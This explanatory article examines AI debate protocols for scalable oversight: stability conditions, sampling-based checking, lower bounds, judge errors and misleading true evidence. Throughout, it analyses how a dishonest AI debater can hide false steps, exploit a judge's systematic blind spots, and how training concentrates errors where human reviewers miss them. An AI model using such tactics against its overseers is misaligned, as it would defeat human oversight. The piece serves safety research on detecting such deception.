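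### How can Bob answer questions he can't solve?

Alice may choose subclaims that are too hard for either debater, so the proof requires only that she can't tell Bob's probabilities from the truth, not that he knows the answers. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced this idea in 2021 as "outcome indistinguishability".

The proof makes this exact by using tests that Alice has enough compute to run. A test takes the question, the subclaims, Bob's probabilities and a set of answers to the subclaims, and returns a number between −1 and 1. Bob succeeds, with tolerance δ, if replacing the true answers with answers drawn from his probabilities changes every test's average result by less than δ. Alice's reward in a round is itself a test. If she could earn a large reward by picking certain subclaims and betting in certain directions, that strategy would distinguish Bob's probabilities from the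 true answers.

The proof builds Bob's strategy by correcting it repeatedly:

1. Bob starts by treating all 2^q combinations of answers to the *q* subclaims as equally likely.
2. If some test can tell his answers from the true ones by at least δ, he shifts his probabilities in the direction that reduces the difference.
3. He repeats this until no such test remains.

Suppose Bob gives every step of a program a 99% chance of being correct, but steps that call an outside library are correct only 95% of the time. Alice can pick a library call, bet that 99% is too high, and gain 0.04 on average. The correction lowers Bob's probability for library calls to 95%, so Alice no longer gains on average from that bet. Bob still can't tell which library calls are faulty, but neither can Alice.

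Bob needs only a limited number of corrections. The procedure is a form of online gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting estimates after each mistake, and a known theorem limits how many mistakes of size δ it can make. Once the corrections stop, Alice can gain only a small multiple of δ in each round. Setting δ to about η/(2*d*) keeps her total gain from these rounds below η. The rest of her reward is the opening reward, which she mostly earns by being right.

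Nobody can run this procedure in practice, however, because finding a test that Bob's current probabilities fail requires the true answers, which may take exponential time to compute. The proof uses the procedure only to show that a short list of corrections exists. Bob's finished strategy applies that list without needing the true answers again, but training would have to find the list, or something equally good, another way.

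### What "comparable compute" means

Brown-Cohen and Irving write that an opponent with "comparable compute" can refute dishonest arguments on average. The theorem measures Bob's compute relative to Alice's. His strategy is a circuit that can run a copy of Alice at each gate, and its size is

O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²)

where *n* is the length of the question in bits. The number of parameters in Alice's neural network doesn't appear, although each run of Alice costs more if her network is larger. The factor that grows fastest is 2^(3q), because Bob keeps track of a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.

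| Subclaims per claim (q) | Combinations of answers | q · 2^(3q) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1,536 |
| 5 | 32 | 163,840 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 10¹⁰ |
| 20 | about a million | about 2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 99 | about 6 × 10²⁹ | about 3 × 10⁹¹ |

The theorem therefore treats *q* as a small constant. With *q* fixed, the computation Bob needs grows only polynomially in *n*, *d* and 1/η, and in that sense is comparable to Alice's. A claim that rests on 99 published papers would require too much computation, at least for the Bob in the proof.

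Even for small *q*, the saving appears only in very large debates. Suppose ρ = 1.5, η = 0.01, and the debate has three subclaims per claim, four levels and a question of 1,000 bits. If the constant hidden in the O is 1, Bob's circuit has about 250 billion gates. The whole tree has only 81 leaves, so he could check them all.

The protocol does better as trees get deeper, but the improvement is slow. The margin η has to stay well below Alice's guaranteed reward, which shrinks by a factor of 1.5 with each level, so each level more than doubles the size of Bob's circuit while tripling the number of leaves. If η is a tenth of the guaranteed reward, his circuit becomes smaller than the tree at a depth of about 100 levels. At that depth, the tree has more than 10⁴⁷ leaves and the guaranteed reward is around 10⁻¹⁸.

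These figures are upper limits from a proof that has to work against every possible Alice. A particular Bob may need far less. In the giant function example, Bob described his probabilities for all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of answers in one sentence. The theorem doesn't establish how often real arguments allow such shortcuts.

### Why must Alice commit first?

Theorem 6.2 uses these guarantees to predict how well-trained debaters would play. Suppose solvability and stability each hold on all but a fraction ε of the questions. Then, in any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader, she answers a fraction greater than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. For ε = 1%, that is more than 95%.

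The argument compares Alice's score when she is honest with her score when she sometimes lies. With ρ = 1.5 and *d* = 4, an honest Alice earns at least 98% of 0.132, or about 0.129. If she lies on a tenth of the questions, Bob can hold her to 90% of 0.132 plus a margin η of 0.0013, or about 0.120. As the leader, she expects Bob's best reply, so she prefers honesty. The difference is less than 0.01 of a point per debate, and the theorem assumes each debater scores within about 0.0013 of its best play.

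Alice must commit first because the proof builds Bob's list of corrections for one particular Alice. Suppose the list has no correction for library calls because the original Alice couldn't tell good ones from bad. If Alice later learns to spot suspicious library calls, she can pick them, bet that Bob's probability is too high, and profit from a false argument. Bob then needs a new list. Li and colleagues note that his winning strategy can depend on Alice's "in a potentially complicated way".

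The order of training therefore matters. If developers update Alice while Bob is still adjusting to her previous strategy, her reward no longer measures what the theorem is about. The natural remedy is to update Bob several times for each update to Alice, though *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that agents in its prover-estimator experiments converged to degenerate strategies.

### The error in the first version

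In their 2025 post, Brown-Cohen and Irving explained stability with an example. If Bob believes each subclaim with 90% probability, he should believe the main claim with, say, 95% probability. A 10% error on each subclaim becomes a 5% error on the main claim, which corresponds to a ρ of one half, the value used in the first version of the theorem.

A vote among three true subclaims would easily meet this condition if Bob's errors were independent, since a 10% chance of error in each subclaim would flip the majority only 2.8% of the time. But he can make the errors occur in pairs, giving each subclaim a probability of 90% and the main claim only 85%.

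This didn't show up in the first version because that version defined stability with conditional probabilities. It covered the case where Bob's probability for each subclaim is nearly right given any answers already drawn for the earlier ones. If each of the three subclaims is at most 10% likely to be wrong whatever came before, the majority flips at most 2.8% of the time.

A Bob who makes errors in pairs doesn't fit that description. If the first subclaim comes out wrong, the second has a 50% chance of being wrong too. This makes his conditional error very large, but Alice can rarely exploit it because the first subclaim comes out wrong only one time in ten. The old condition therefore didn't limit how far he could mislead the protocol while losing little.

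The corrected version uses marginal probabilities (how often each subclaim comes out wrong overall), which makes the condition harder to satisfy. Bob can always make his errors coincide, so if the conclusion depends on the subclaims at all, errors of 10% in each can flip it at least 10% of the time. So ρ is never below 1, and errors can't shrink on their way up the tree as they did in the 2025 example. However, the new theorem accepts any ρ, though a larger ρ shrinks Alice's reward. An argument whose errors accumulate, which would have failed the old condition outright, can now qualify, but the reward may be too small to be useful.

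### Does this solve the problem of obfuscated arguments?

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post soon after it appeared. She was impressed by the technical work, particularly by a formal model that allowed meaningful proofs. But she didn't think it should substantially change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions into parts. She also found the paper's title, which mentions avoiding obfuscation, a bit misleading. Irving replied that he agreed with her comment.

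Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness, and she didn't think the new protocol solved her own physics examples. The scoring supports her because the debaters in those honest arguments disagreed by at most about four percentage points on any final claim. An honest Alice who bet on one would therefore gain only about 0.04.

Jacob Pfau, who worked on the debate safety case, thought that many people who knew about the problem should still change their minds, because they had not realized that it affects only completeness. He asked whether Barnes might instead doubt the soundness result, since proving that a small Bob exists may be too weak to matter in practice. Barnes restated her point about completeness in reply.

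Barnes saw two broad reasons for hope. The first is that the problem may seldom arise. Her recipe for hiding an error in an argument on any subject may not work in practice, or honest debaters may usually have a short and stable argument for whatever they know. She thought it was easy to find counterexamples to this last possibility, such as translating from a language with no parallel texts, but allowed that they might be rare. The second reason is that the honest debaters in her experiments might have chosen poor tactics, and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

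The other hope is a protocol that accepts a long, fragile argument when the debaters would quickly know where any error was. Such a protocol would accept a primality test, because mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly see whether a proposed lemma is correct, but not a search through intervals for a factor. Prover-estimator debate doesn't draw this distinction, because it rewards Alice according to the stability of her argument, regardless of whether she would know where an error was.

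Brown-Cohen and Irving say they do not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. They propose using independent evidence to make arguments stable. If many separate observations support each fact the judge must settle, a vote among them can give the right answer despite a few errors. They leave open whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim can tell if they are independent, and whether a weaker condition would be enough.

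Irving added in the comments that solvability and stability have to hold at the same time. One can rewrite any computation algebraically so that a single error would show up in many places, which gives stability by providing plenty of independent evidence. But Alice would then have to answer questions about the rewritten version, and nothing guarantees that she can.

Pfau proposed measuring how often stable arguments exist. Two debaters could see a textbook proof hidden from the judge, and argue about whether the book uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. A dishonest debater could offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show which proof is in the book. The honest debater would have to argue about which proof is more natural or clearer, and Pfau said he didn't know what independent evidence for that would look like.

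## How sensitive to error may an argument be?

In prover-estimator debate, an argument's stability depends on the true answers to its subclaims, which the judge doesn't know. Li and colleagues instead measure stability using the answers Alice claims, which everyone can see. Bob can therefore check whether an argument is too fragile before he knows whether it is true. If the argument is stable enough, he can pick a subclaim at random and have a known chance of catching a lie.

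### A vote among 99 papers

In the earlier example, a statistical assumption counts as justified if a majority of the papers in the field are correct and support it. Alice claims that the assumption is justified, and the field has 99 papers.

Alice says that 66 of the papers support the assumption. If her conclusion is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of those 66 answers are false. Even if Bob has read none of the papers, he can pick one of the 66 answers at random and have at least a 17 in 66 chance, about 26%, of picking a false one.

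If Alice says that only 50 papers support her, a single false answer would make her conclusion wrong, and Bob may have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets Bob object that her claim is too sensitive to error. If he does, she loses without anyone opening a paper.

If a dishonest Alice claims a narrow majority, Bob rejects her argument as fragile. If she claims a wide one, she has to lie about more papers. For example, if she claims that all 99 papers support her when only 49 do, she lies about 50 of them, and Bob catches a lie slightly more than half the time by checking one paper at random.

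### Two linear programs

Counting is enough to measure a vote's sensitivity to error, but other rules need a more general measure. Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity, which comes from query complexity, the study of how much of an input an algorithm must read. It is defined by a linear program, a problem of making a sum as large or as small as possible while keeping other sums within limits.

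Take Alice's answers to the *q* subclaims as given. A set of subclaims is sensitive if reversing her answers to exactly those subclaims would reverse the conclusion. Each sensitive set B gets a weight w(B) of zero or more:

maximize the sum of w(B) over all sensitive sets B, so that for each subclaim, the weights of the sets containing it add up to at most 1

The largest possible total weight is the fractional block sensitivity. If the conclusion needs all *q* subclaims and Alice says that all are true, each subclaim is a sensitive set by itself. Each can have weight 1, so the sensitivity is *q*. If she claims 50 papers out of 99, each of the 50 is also a sensitive set, so the sensitivity is 50.

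If she claims 66, every sensitive set must include at least 17 of them. We give equal weight to every set of exactly 17, so that the weights of the sets containing any given paper add up to 1. Adding these sums over the 66 papers gives 66, but this counts each set's weight 17 times, once for each paper in it, so the total weight is 66/17, or about 3.9.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that this quantity equals stability. To do so, they treat the weights as a dishonest debater's plan for making errors coincide. In the earlier vote among three true subclaims, the errors came in pairs. Each pair gets a weight of ½, which gives the same total of 1.5.

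Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, with the same optimal value. This one gives a weight t(i), again zero or more, to each subclaim *i*:

minimize the sum of t(i) over all subclaims, so that the weights in every sensitive set add up to at least 1

For the vote of 66 to 33, the solution is a weight of 1/17 on each of the 66 papers and 0 on the rest. Any 17 of the 66 then have a total weight of 1, and all the weights sum to 66/17, which matches the first program. Bob divides each weight by this sum to get his sampling probabilities, so he picks each of the 66 papers with probability 1/66 and never picks one that Alice says is against her.

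| Alice's answers | What overturns the conclusion | Sensitivity | Bob's minimum chance of picking a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 of 99 papers in favour | Any 50 of the 99 | 2.0 | 51% |
| 66 of 99 papers in favour | Any 17 of the 66 | 3.9 | 26% |
| 50 of 99 papers in favour | Any one of the 50 | 50 | 2% |
| All *q* required subclaims true | Any one of the *q* | *q* | 1 in *q* |

Bob often does best by examining some claims more often than others. Suppose everyone agrees that a drug works if one large trial shows it and at least two of three smaller studies do too. Alice says that all four show it. Her argument fails if she is wrong about the large trial or about any two of the smaller studies. The dual gives the large trial a weight of 1 and each smaller study ½, for a sum of 2.5. Dividing each weight by the sum, Bob examines the large trial 40% of the time and each smaller study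 20% of the time. If Alice lied only about the large trial, he catches the lie 40% of the time, but he would catch it only 25% of the time if he examined all four equally often. Li and colleagues point out that the robustness condition in Chen and colleagues' single-prover protocols corresponds to the special case of equal weights.

With *q* subclaims, there can be up to 2^*q* − 1 sensitive sets, so the calculation could become very large for a complicated rule. But votes and lists of requirements are symmetrical enough that a simple formula works.

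### The protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule for combining answers, the number of levels *d* and a limit ρ on sensitivity. Alice answers the original question yes or no. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice breaks the current claim into *q* subclaims and answers each one yes or no. If the rule doesn't turn those answers into the answer she gave for the claim, she loses.
2. Bob solves the dual program for her answers. If the sensitivity is above ρ, she loses.
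3. Otherwise, Bob draws one subclaim using the probabilities from the dual. The debate continues with that subclaim and the answer Alice gave for it.

After *d* levels, the oracle answers the remaining question, and Alice wins if its answer matches hers.

An honest Alice always wins if she has a tree that stays within the limit and can answer every claim in it. Her answers are consistent because they are all correct. She can defend whichever subclaim comes up, so Bob gains nothing by drawing subclaims with the wrong probabilities. He also can't win with a false objection about sensitivity, because software can check the calculation using only the agreed rule and Alice's answers.

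Suppose Alice submits the giant Python function from the earlier example and claims that all 100 steps are correct. This claim has a sensitivity of 100, so if the limit is below 100, Bob objects and wins, even if every step is correct.

### Why a wrong answer gets caught

Theorem 4.2 states that if Alice answers the original question wrongly, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, whatever she does afterwards.

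The proof follows her wrong answer down the tree. If her answer to the current claim is wrong, at least one of her answers to its subclaims is wrong too, because the rule turns correct answers into a correct conclusion. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Reversing her answers on B would make all her answers correct and so reverse her conclusion, so B is a sensitive set. Bob doesn't know which subclaims are in B, but the dual gives every sensitive set a weight of at least 1 and all the weights add up to at most ρ, so he draws a subclaim from B with probability at least 1/ρ.

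When he does, Alice has to defend a wrong answer at the next level, where the same reasoning applies. With probability at least 1/ρ^*d*, either Alice fails a check along the way or Bob follows the error through all *d* levels to the bottom, where the oracle contradicts her.

For ρ = 1.5 and *d* = 4, this probability is about 0.20, so a dishonest Alice may win a single run 80% of the time. But if the judge makes no errors, an honest Alice never loses a run, so a single loss is enough to reject Alice's answer. Fourteen runs are enough to catch a wrong answer with 95% probability. Each run requires one human judgment, so this takes 14 judgments, whereas checking every leaf of a tree with three subclaims per claim takes 81.

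The savings can be much larger in wider trees. With 99 subclaims per claim, three levels and a sensitivity of 66/17 at every step, 174 runs give the same 95%. Alice gives 297 answers per run, or about 52,000 in all, while the tree has 970,299 leaves. But if every vote were 50 to 49, ρ^*d* would be 125,000. Reaching 95% would then take about 374,000 runs, and Alice would write far more answers than the whole tree contains.

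Li and colleagues note that doubly-efficient debate could settle any of these trees with one question to the judge. The debaters would then have to work through every leaf, which recursive debate is meant to avoid.

### How it differs from prover-estimator debate

The two protocols can handle the same questions, because they place the same condition on the argument.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Li and colleagues' protocol |
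|---|---|---|
| Who answers the subclaims | Bob, with probabilities | Alice, with yes or no |
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| Honest Alice with a stable tree | Averages at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) | Wins every run |
| Alice who always answers wrongly | Averages less than η over many questions | Loses each question with probability at least 1/ρ^*d* |
| Bob's strategy | Corrections built for one particular Alice | The same calculation against every Alice |

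In the new protocol, Bob needs only the rule and Alice's answers, so he no longer has to know which subclaim is false or find probabilities that Alice can't beat. In the formal model, a short program with a source of random numbers could play his part.

The guarantee is also worst-case. Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that they believed an average-case analysis was necessary, and they left making this precise as an open question. Li and colleagues' proof, which Brown-Cohen co-wrote, doesn't average over questions.

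Li and colleagues also claim that honest play is a dominant strategy for both debaters. For Bob, this is only approximately true, and only over many runs. In a single run, if Bob can see which subclaim is false, he does better by picking it than by drawing one at random. Over enough runs, drawing at random wins almost every time against a wrong answer, so Bob has little to gain by picking the subclaim himself.

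Honesty is Alice's dominant strategy only if she has an argument whose sensitivity is within the limit. Suppose the limit is 4, and 60 of the 99 papers support a true conclusion. An honest report of this has a sensitivity of 60/11, about 5.5, so she loses immediately. If she claims 66 papers, six of her answers are false, but Bob draws one of those only 9% of the time. Exaggerating is then her best way to defend a correct answer, and Theorem 4.2 doesn't rule this out because it covers only wrong answers to the original question. A limit of 6 would allow the honest report, but it would more than triple ρ^*d* in a three-level debate.

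Barnes's objection to prover-estimator debate applies here too, because this protocol rejects the same long, fragile arguments from honest experts.

### Could another protocol ask fewer questions?

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol that treats human judgment as a black box can do much better. They combine an honest Bob and the judge into one checker that sees the whole tree, can exchange any messages with Alice, and can ask the oracle *m* questions. If every step in the tree has sensitivity at least ρ, some other set of human answers would reverse the truth of the main claim while changing the checker's probability of accepting it by at most *m*/ρ^*d*.

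A vote of 66 to 33 shows why. If 17 of the 66 papers, chosen at random, are flawed, the conclusion is reversed, but each paper has only a 26% chance of being among the 17. A checker that looks at one paper misses the flawed ones at least 74% of the time. Until it finds one, it sees exactly what it would have seen if the conclusion had been true, because a dishonest Alice can say whatever an honest one would have said. With more levels, an error can be in more places, and each question has only a 1/ρ^*d* chance of finding it.

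For the three-level tree with every vote split 66 to 33, a checker needs at least 56 questions to accept every true claim and reject a false one 95% of the time. Li and colleagues' protocol uses 174, about three times as many.

The bound counts Bob's questions to the oracle as well as the judge's, so it doesn't conflict with doubly-efficient debate. In that protocol, the judge asks one question, but Bob has to predict the answers to all the others.

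The proof also requires a different question at every leaf. Suppose a program has 100 functions, and each works if the production environment runs the documented version of a library. Looking up one version number settles the claim that all 100 work, but the claim has a sensitivity of 100, so Li and colleagues' protocol would reject the argument under any sensitivity limit below 100.

Li and colleagues call their protocol "instance optimal" because the bound applies to each tree, not just the hardest one. The bound doesn't rule out that Alice could find an argument for the same claim that is less sensitive to error.

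### Proofs, code and evidence

The general method of halving a computation, for which ρ is 2, gains nothing from this protocol. A computation of T steps has log₂ T levels, so ρ^*d* = 2^(log₂ T) = T, and Bob's chance of catching an error is the same as if he had picked one step at random. Splitting the computation into ten parts instead of two raises ρ to 10 but reduces the number of levels to log₁₀ T, so ρ^*d* is still T.

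A tree of votes can have just as many leaves but a far smaller ρ^*d*. With three subclaims per claim and 13 levels, it has about 1.6 million leaves. If each claim needs two of its three subclaims to be true, and all three always are, ρ^*d* is about 195. If only two are true every time, ρ rises to 2 and ρ^*d* to 8,192.

A fragile step does little harm in a short argument. In a comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes wrote that stability and compactness trade off against each other, and that what matters is how quickly exploring the tree yields evidence about who is dishonest. If each step has sensitivity ρ and the argument has *d* levels, ρ^*d* expresses this trade-off exactly. Two levels with ρ = 4 give 16, about the same as seven levels with ρ = 1.5, which give about 17. A negligence claim needs duty, breach and harm, so the step that combines them has a sensitivity of only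 3.

Long mathematical proofs are the clearest example of arguments that are too sensitive to error, because they usually need every step to be right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues express the optimistic hope that every relevant question either depends precisely on each subclaim, as proofs do, or rests on noisy evidence. Debaters could then write the mathematical parts in Lean, where a computer checks every step, and debate the rest. People would still have to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim.

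Code is harder to classify. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would have Alice provide enough tests that together they make it likely the code works, even if Bob doubts each one. This suits a claim about how a program usually behaves, but it is less suitable for the claim that a program contains no backdoor, because a program whose backdoor opens only for one password could pass every test. The no-backdoor claim holds only if every function is clean, so a program with 1,000 functions gives a sensitivity of 1,000.

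The opposite claim, that there is a backdoor, is as stable as any argument can be. If Alice names the function that contains it, her conclusion can be wrong only if that one answer is wrong, so the sensitivity is 1. Bob checks that function every time. The protocol is therefore much better at confirming a reported defect than at certifying that no defect exists.

For empirical claims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be small when many uncertain pieces of evidence decide the question. Their example is a drug that two thirds of studies find effective. Up to a sixth of all the studies could have critical flaws without changing the majority, which gives ρ = 4. But neither paper measures ρ in real disputes, and ρ rises quickly as opinion becomes more evenly divided, reaching about 9 if 55 of 99 papers agree.

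Li and colleagues consider the limit natural when people make the judgments, because an argument that depends on many fuzzy judgments all being right deserves suspicion. This is a good reason to distrust a long chain of impressions about the literature, but it is less convincing for a security review, where the question requires every part to be sound.

Repeating the judgments doesn't make a fragile argument stable. A vote among independent pieces of evidence, or among several people, protects against occasional random errors, but a dishonest Alice can choose where to put her errors. Suppose a conclusion is right only if all 100 of its steps are right, and Alice reports how five people would judge each step. To hide one wrong step, she has to falsify only three of the 500 answers. If Bob checks one answer at random, he finds a false one 0.6% of the time, compared with 1% when there was one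 answer per step. A vote lowers the argument's sensitivity to error only when it replaces the requirement that every step be right, as it does in the example of the 99 papers.

### Human judgment as a black box

The lower bound assumes that the checker can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. This limit can be avoided for ordinary computations. By the theorem IP = PSPACE, a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of the correct answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class that the 2018 debate protocol reaches with two provers.

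The proof turns logic into arithmetic. "x and y" becomes x × y, and "not x" becomes 1 − x. These give the usual logical results when x and y are 0 or 1, but the verifier can also try other numbers. For example, if x = 3 and y = 5, "x and y" is 15. If the prover gives a false formula for part of a computation, even to hide a single error, it will disagree with the true formula at almost every number the verifier might try, so the verifier can usually catch the lie by trying one random number.

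This works only if the verifier has a formula for every step. A person can say whether a study has a clear flaw, but cannot say what the answer would be if a bit in the study's text were 3 instead of 0 or 1.

A result relativizes if it remains true when everyone in the protocol can consult the same black box. The 2018 theorem relativizes, but IP = PSPACE doesn't. Chen and colleagues cite the view of AISI's alignment team that an interactive proof result has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Li and colleagues, however, argue that further progress requires relaxing the black-box assumption, because their protocol already comes close to the best that black-box questions allow. They doubt that the arithmetic method could work for people, since one would essentially have to "read the code" of human judgment, but they think a weaker relaxation might help.

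Chen and colleagues show that if the oracle is a polynomial of low degree, one prover can convince a judge who asks the oracle a single question, even when the computation is fragile. This protocol is secure only against provers that run in polynomial time. It could apply to a database, because a standard method converts any database into such a polynomial. They describe it as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn, but they don't show that human judgment is such an oracle.

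Replacing the person with an AI judge would also make the judge's workings accessible, since anyone with access to the model could read its program. But a proof about that program would establish only what the AI judge would output, and someone would still have to show that people would give the same answers.

Li and colleagues mention that Bob's own abilities might offer another way past the bound. Their proof lets Alice use any strategy, and their Bob never uses the fact that he may be able to solve the same problems she can. A better protocol might exploit the limits on what Alice can compute. The earlier idea of testing her with a number whose factors Bob already knows is one attempt to do this.

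## How accurate must the judge be?

The theorems for all four protocols assume the oracle's answer is correct, but real judges make mistakes. A judge who wrongly answers the small question at the end of a debate will give the wrong verdict even if the honest side plays perfectly.

### Three ways to be wrong

In the dispute over the code change, the judge had to look up which version of a library production runs. A judge who misreads the version number makes a random error, which a colleague probably wouldn't repeat. A judge who looks at the page for the test environment, because everyone at the company believes it covers production too, makes a systematic error. Taking a majority vote among colleagues helps only with the misreading. If each person misreads the number 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong only 0.7% of the time. But if 60% of the staff trust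 the wrong page, a majority of three is wrong 65% of the time and a majority of 101 is wrong 98% of the time.

The version of doubly-efficient debate designed for divided opinion handles disagreement and chance by repeating questions and requiring the Lipschitz condition. But if most people share a misconception, the protocol still treats it as correct.

Judges can also be poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence doesn't match how often they are right. The Brier score measures calibration and accuracy together, as the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge who always says 50% scores 0.25. A judge who always says 90% and is right 70% of the time also scores 0.25, because the large penalties for confident mistakes cancel the benefit of higher accuracy. Calibration matters whenever the verdict depends on small differences in probability,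 as in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates. A judge who is right only 90% of the time when claiming to be 99% sure can't settle such a debate.

### A judge who errs at random

Simple arithmetic, which none of the papers sets out, shows what random errors do to Li and colleagues' protocol. Suppose the judge is wrong on 5% of the questions at the leaves, whichever side is telling the truth. An honest Alice defends a true answer at every leaf, so she loses 5% of runs. A dishonest Alice loses if Bob reaches a false answer and the judge gets it right, or if Bob reaches a true answer and the judge gets it wrong. If *c* is Bob's chance of reaching a false answer, she loses with probability

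0.95*c* + 0.05(1 − *c*) = 0.05 + 0.9*c*

With an error-free judge, one loss was enough to reject Alice's answer. When the judge can make mistakes, the protocol has to compare how often she loses with how often an honest debater would. The last two columns give the approximate number of runs needed to catch 95% of dishonest Alices while clearing at least 95% of honest ones.

| Bob's chance of reaching a false answer | Honest Alice loses | Dishonest Alice loses | Runs with a perfect judge | Runs with a 5% error rate |
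|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 64 | 5% | 6.4% | 190 | 2,900 |
| 0.20 | 5% | about 23% | 14 | 40 |

The first row applies to an argument with six levels and a sensitivity of 2 at each, and the second to one with four levels and a sensitivity of 1.5. The same judge error rate multiplies the resources needed by about 15 in the first debate but only about three in the second, so the judge can also be less accurate when the argument is robust.

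Keeping the rule that one loss is enough would require a much better judge. With a 5% error rate, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 14 runs 51% of the time. Reducing that to 5% would require a judge that makes at most one mistake in about 270 questions. For the 190 runs in the first row, the limit is one in about 3,700.

### Errors that a debater can find

Now suppose an argument has 64 leaves and the judge always gets the same three wrong, an error rate of 4.7%. If the rules let Bob choose the path, a dishonest Bob who knows which three these are can lead every debate to one of them, so the honest Alice always loses.

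Li and colleagues' protocol draws the path at random, so Bob can't do this. But Alice still chooses the argument. Suppose her claim requires all 64 leaves to be true, but one is false, and she has arranged for it to be one of the three leaves that the judge gets wrong. She loses only when Bob draws one of the other two, which happens 3.1% of the time. An honest Alice with 64 true leaves and the same judge loses 4.7% of the time. The dishonest Alice therefore loses less often than the honest one, and more runs only make this difference clearer.

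Longer arguments make this worse. If a transcript has a million steps and the judge is right about 99.99% of them, a dishonest Bob could still successfully dispute 100 correct steps, and in doubly-efficient debate he needs only one.

Debaters don't have to understand the judge to find such errors, because training rewards any argument that wins. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in AI-generated research, where optimization concentrates mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. Developers can block the weaknesses they know about. In one setting without a critic, Kenton and colleagues warn the judge that Alice may cite mathematical results that don't exist, and tell it to mark a solution incorrect if it relies on an advanced result without proving it. That rule protects soundness but reduces completeness, since some of the rejected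 citations will be genuine.

### Can true statements mislead a careful judge?

A judge may also reach a false conclusion without misreading any evidence. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies this with a simple model called feature debate.

In this model, the world is a long list of features, and the correct answer, a number between 0 and 1, depends on some of them. Both debaters see the whole list. Each gives an answer, and then for N rounds they take turns revealing one feature each. They have no reason to lie about a feature because the judge can check it. The judge knows how likely every possible world is and updates correctly on each revealed feature, but ignores that the debaters chose what to reveal. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final estimate wins.

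If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate produces the right answer because either debater can reveal all of them without help. With N + 1 features, the worst-case error is as large as possible for some questions, and the average error is ½ for others.

Suppose a bridge is safe only if all 20 of its bolts are sound, and the judge initially gives each bolt an even chance of being sound. All 20 are sound, but the debate has only ten rounds, so the honest debater shows the judge just ten of them. The opponent talks about irrelevant details. The judge now gives the bridge a 1 in 1,024 chance of being safe, although every statement was true and the judge calculated correctly. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair, because one side needs a much longer argument than the other.

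In some debates, the judge's verdict can keep changing until the last move. Suppose six switches control a lamp, which is on if an odd number of them are up. The judge thinks each switch has only a 1% chance of being up, but all six are up. Each time a debater reveals another raised switch, the judge changes sides and is at least 95% sure of the new answer. The judge's confidence partway through such a debate therefore doesn't show that the judge is right.

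An opponent can also use up the judge's patience with distracting evidence. Someone who opposes the bridge might reveal that its original steel came from a recalled batch. This is true and alarming, but the builders replaced the steel, and the honest debater has to use turns to show that. If each accusation takes three turns to answer, answering four takes twelve, which is more than the honest debater has in ten rounds.

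Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for some of these failures by reversing the order in which the debaters speak. In their model, the debater who speaks second has an advantage. If optimal play leads the judge to 30% in one order and 70% in the other, debaters may settle on an answer that is wrong by at least 20 percentage points, whatever the true answer is. The test doesn't detect every failure. In the bridge example, the judge would be wrong in both orders.

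Feature debate works much better when each argument is independent evidence. Suppose the judge begins with even odds that a used car is reliable. The seller has three facts that multiply the odds in favour by 8, 4 and 2, and the critic has two that divide them by 4 and 2. Both use their strongest facts first. After two rounds, the odds are 32 to 8, or 80% in favour. The seller's remaining fact would raise this to 89%, so the judge is already close. The judge can also stop early if the side that is behind has only weak arguments left. If that side's strongest remaining fact doubles the odds in its favour, it can multiply them by at most eight in three more turns.

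The judge can also get an approximate answer early if each successive feature matters less. In another version of the model, an argument reveals only part of a feature, such as the city where someone lives but not the street. Each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it. After 100 rounds, the error is below a thousandth of the largest possible difference between two answers.

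All these results concern a judge who starts with the right probabilities. Kovařík and Carey suggest future work on judges with biased starting points, and note that their worst cases might then become normal. The used car example shows one way this could happen. If the judge distrusts used cars and starts at 10% instead of 50%, the same debate ends at 31% instead of 80%. This reverses the verdict even though the judge updates correctly on the evidence.

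### Errors in unknown places

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposed changing the debate rules for a judge who makes systematic errors. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then mark up to a fraction ε of the questions in advance and write the answers to them himself.

If Alice's false argument relies on questions that people get wrong, Bob can mark those questions and correct the answers. But a dishonest Bob can mark questions that people get right and falsify the answers. With unlimited compute on both sides, Alice can therefore win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to errors on an ε-fraction of questions. This change, like Li and colleagues' protocol, gives up some correct answers to protect against false ones.

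The judge's error rate depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only one in 1,000 of the questions they normally meet. But if training leads debaters to focus 90% of their disputes on the questions people get wrong, the judge will be wrong 90% of the time. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters bring to the judge, but they would still have to assume that people answer most of them correctly. They may not know the distribution of questions people normally meet well enough to measure accuracy on that instead.

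Bob also can't write down his decision about every possible question. Irving's solution is to save a copy of Bob, as in cross-examination, after Bob has seen the question under debate. This copy is called Cliff. Whenever the judge is about to answer a question, a fresh copy of Cliff says whether to reject the answer, and the protocol checks on a random sample that he doesn't reject too many. Cliff then has to anticipate the whole debate before it starts, which could be very hard. Building him up gradually might help, but Irving did not know how to do this, because different branches of an argument may lead to overlapping questions for the judge. He was also unsure how much of the guarantee would hold if the debaters had limited compute.

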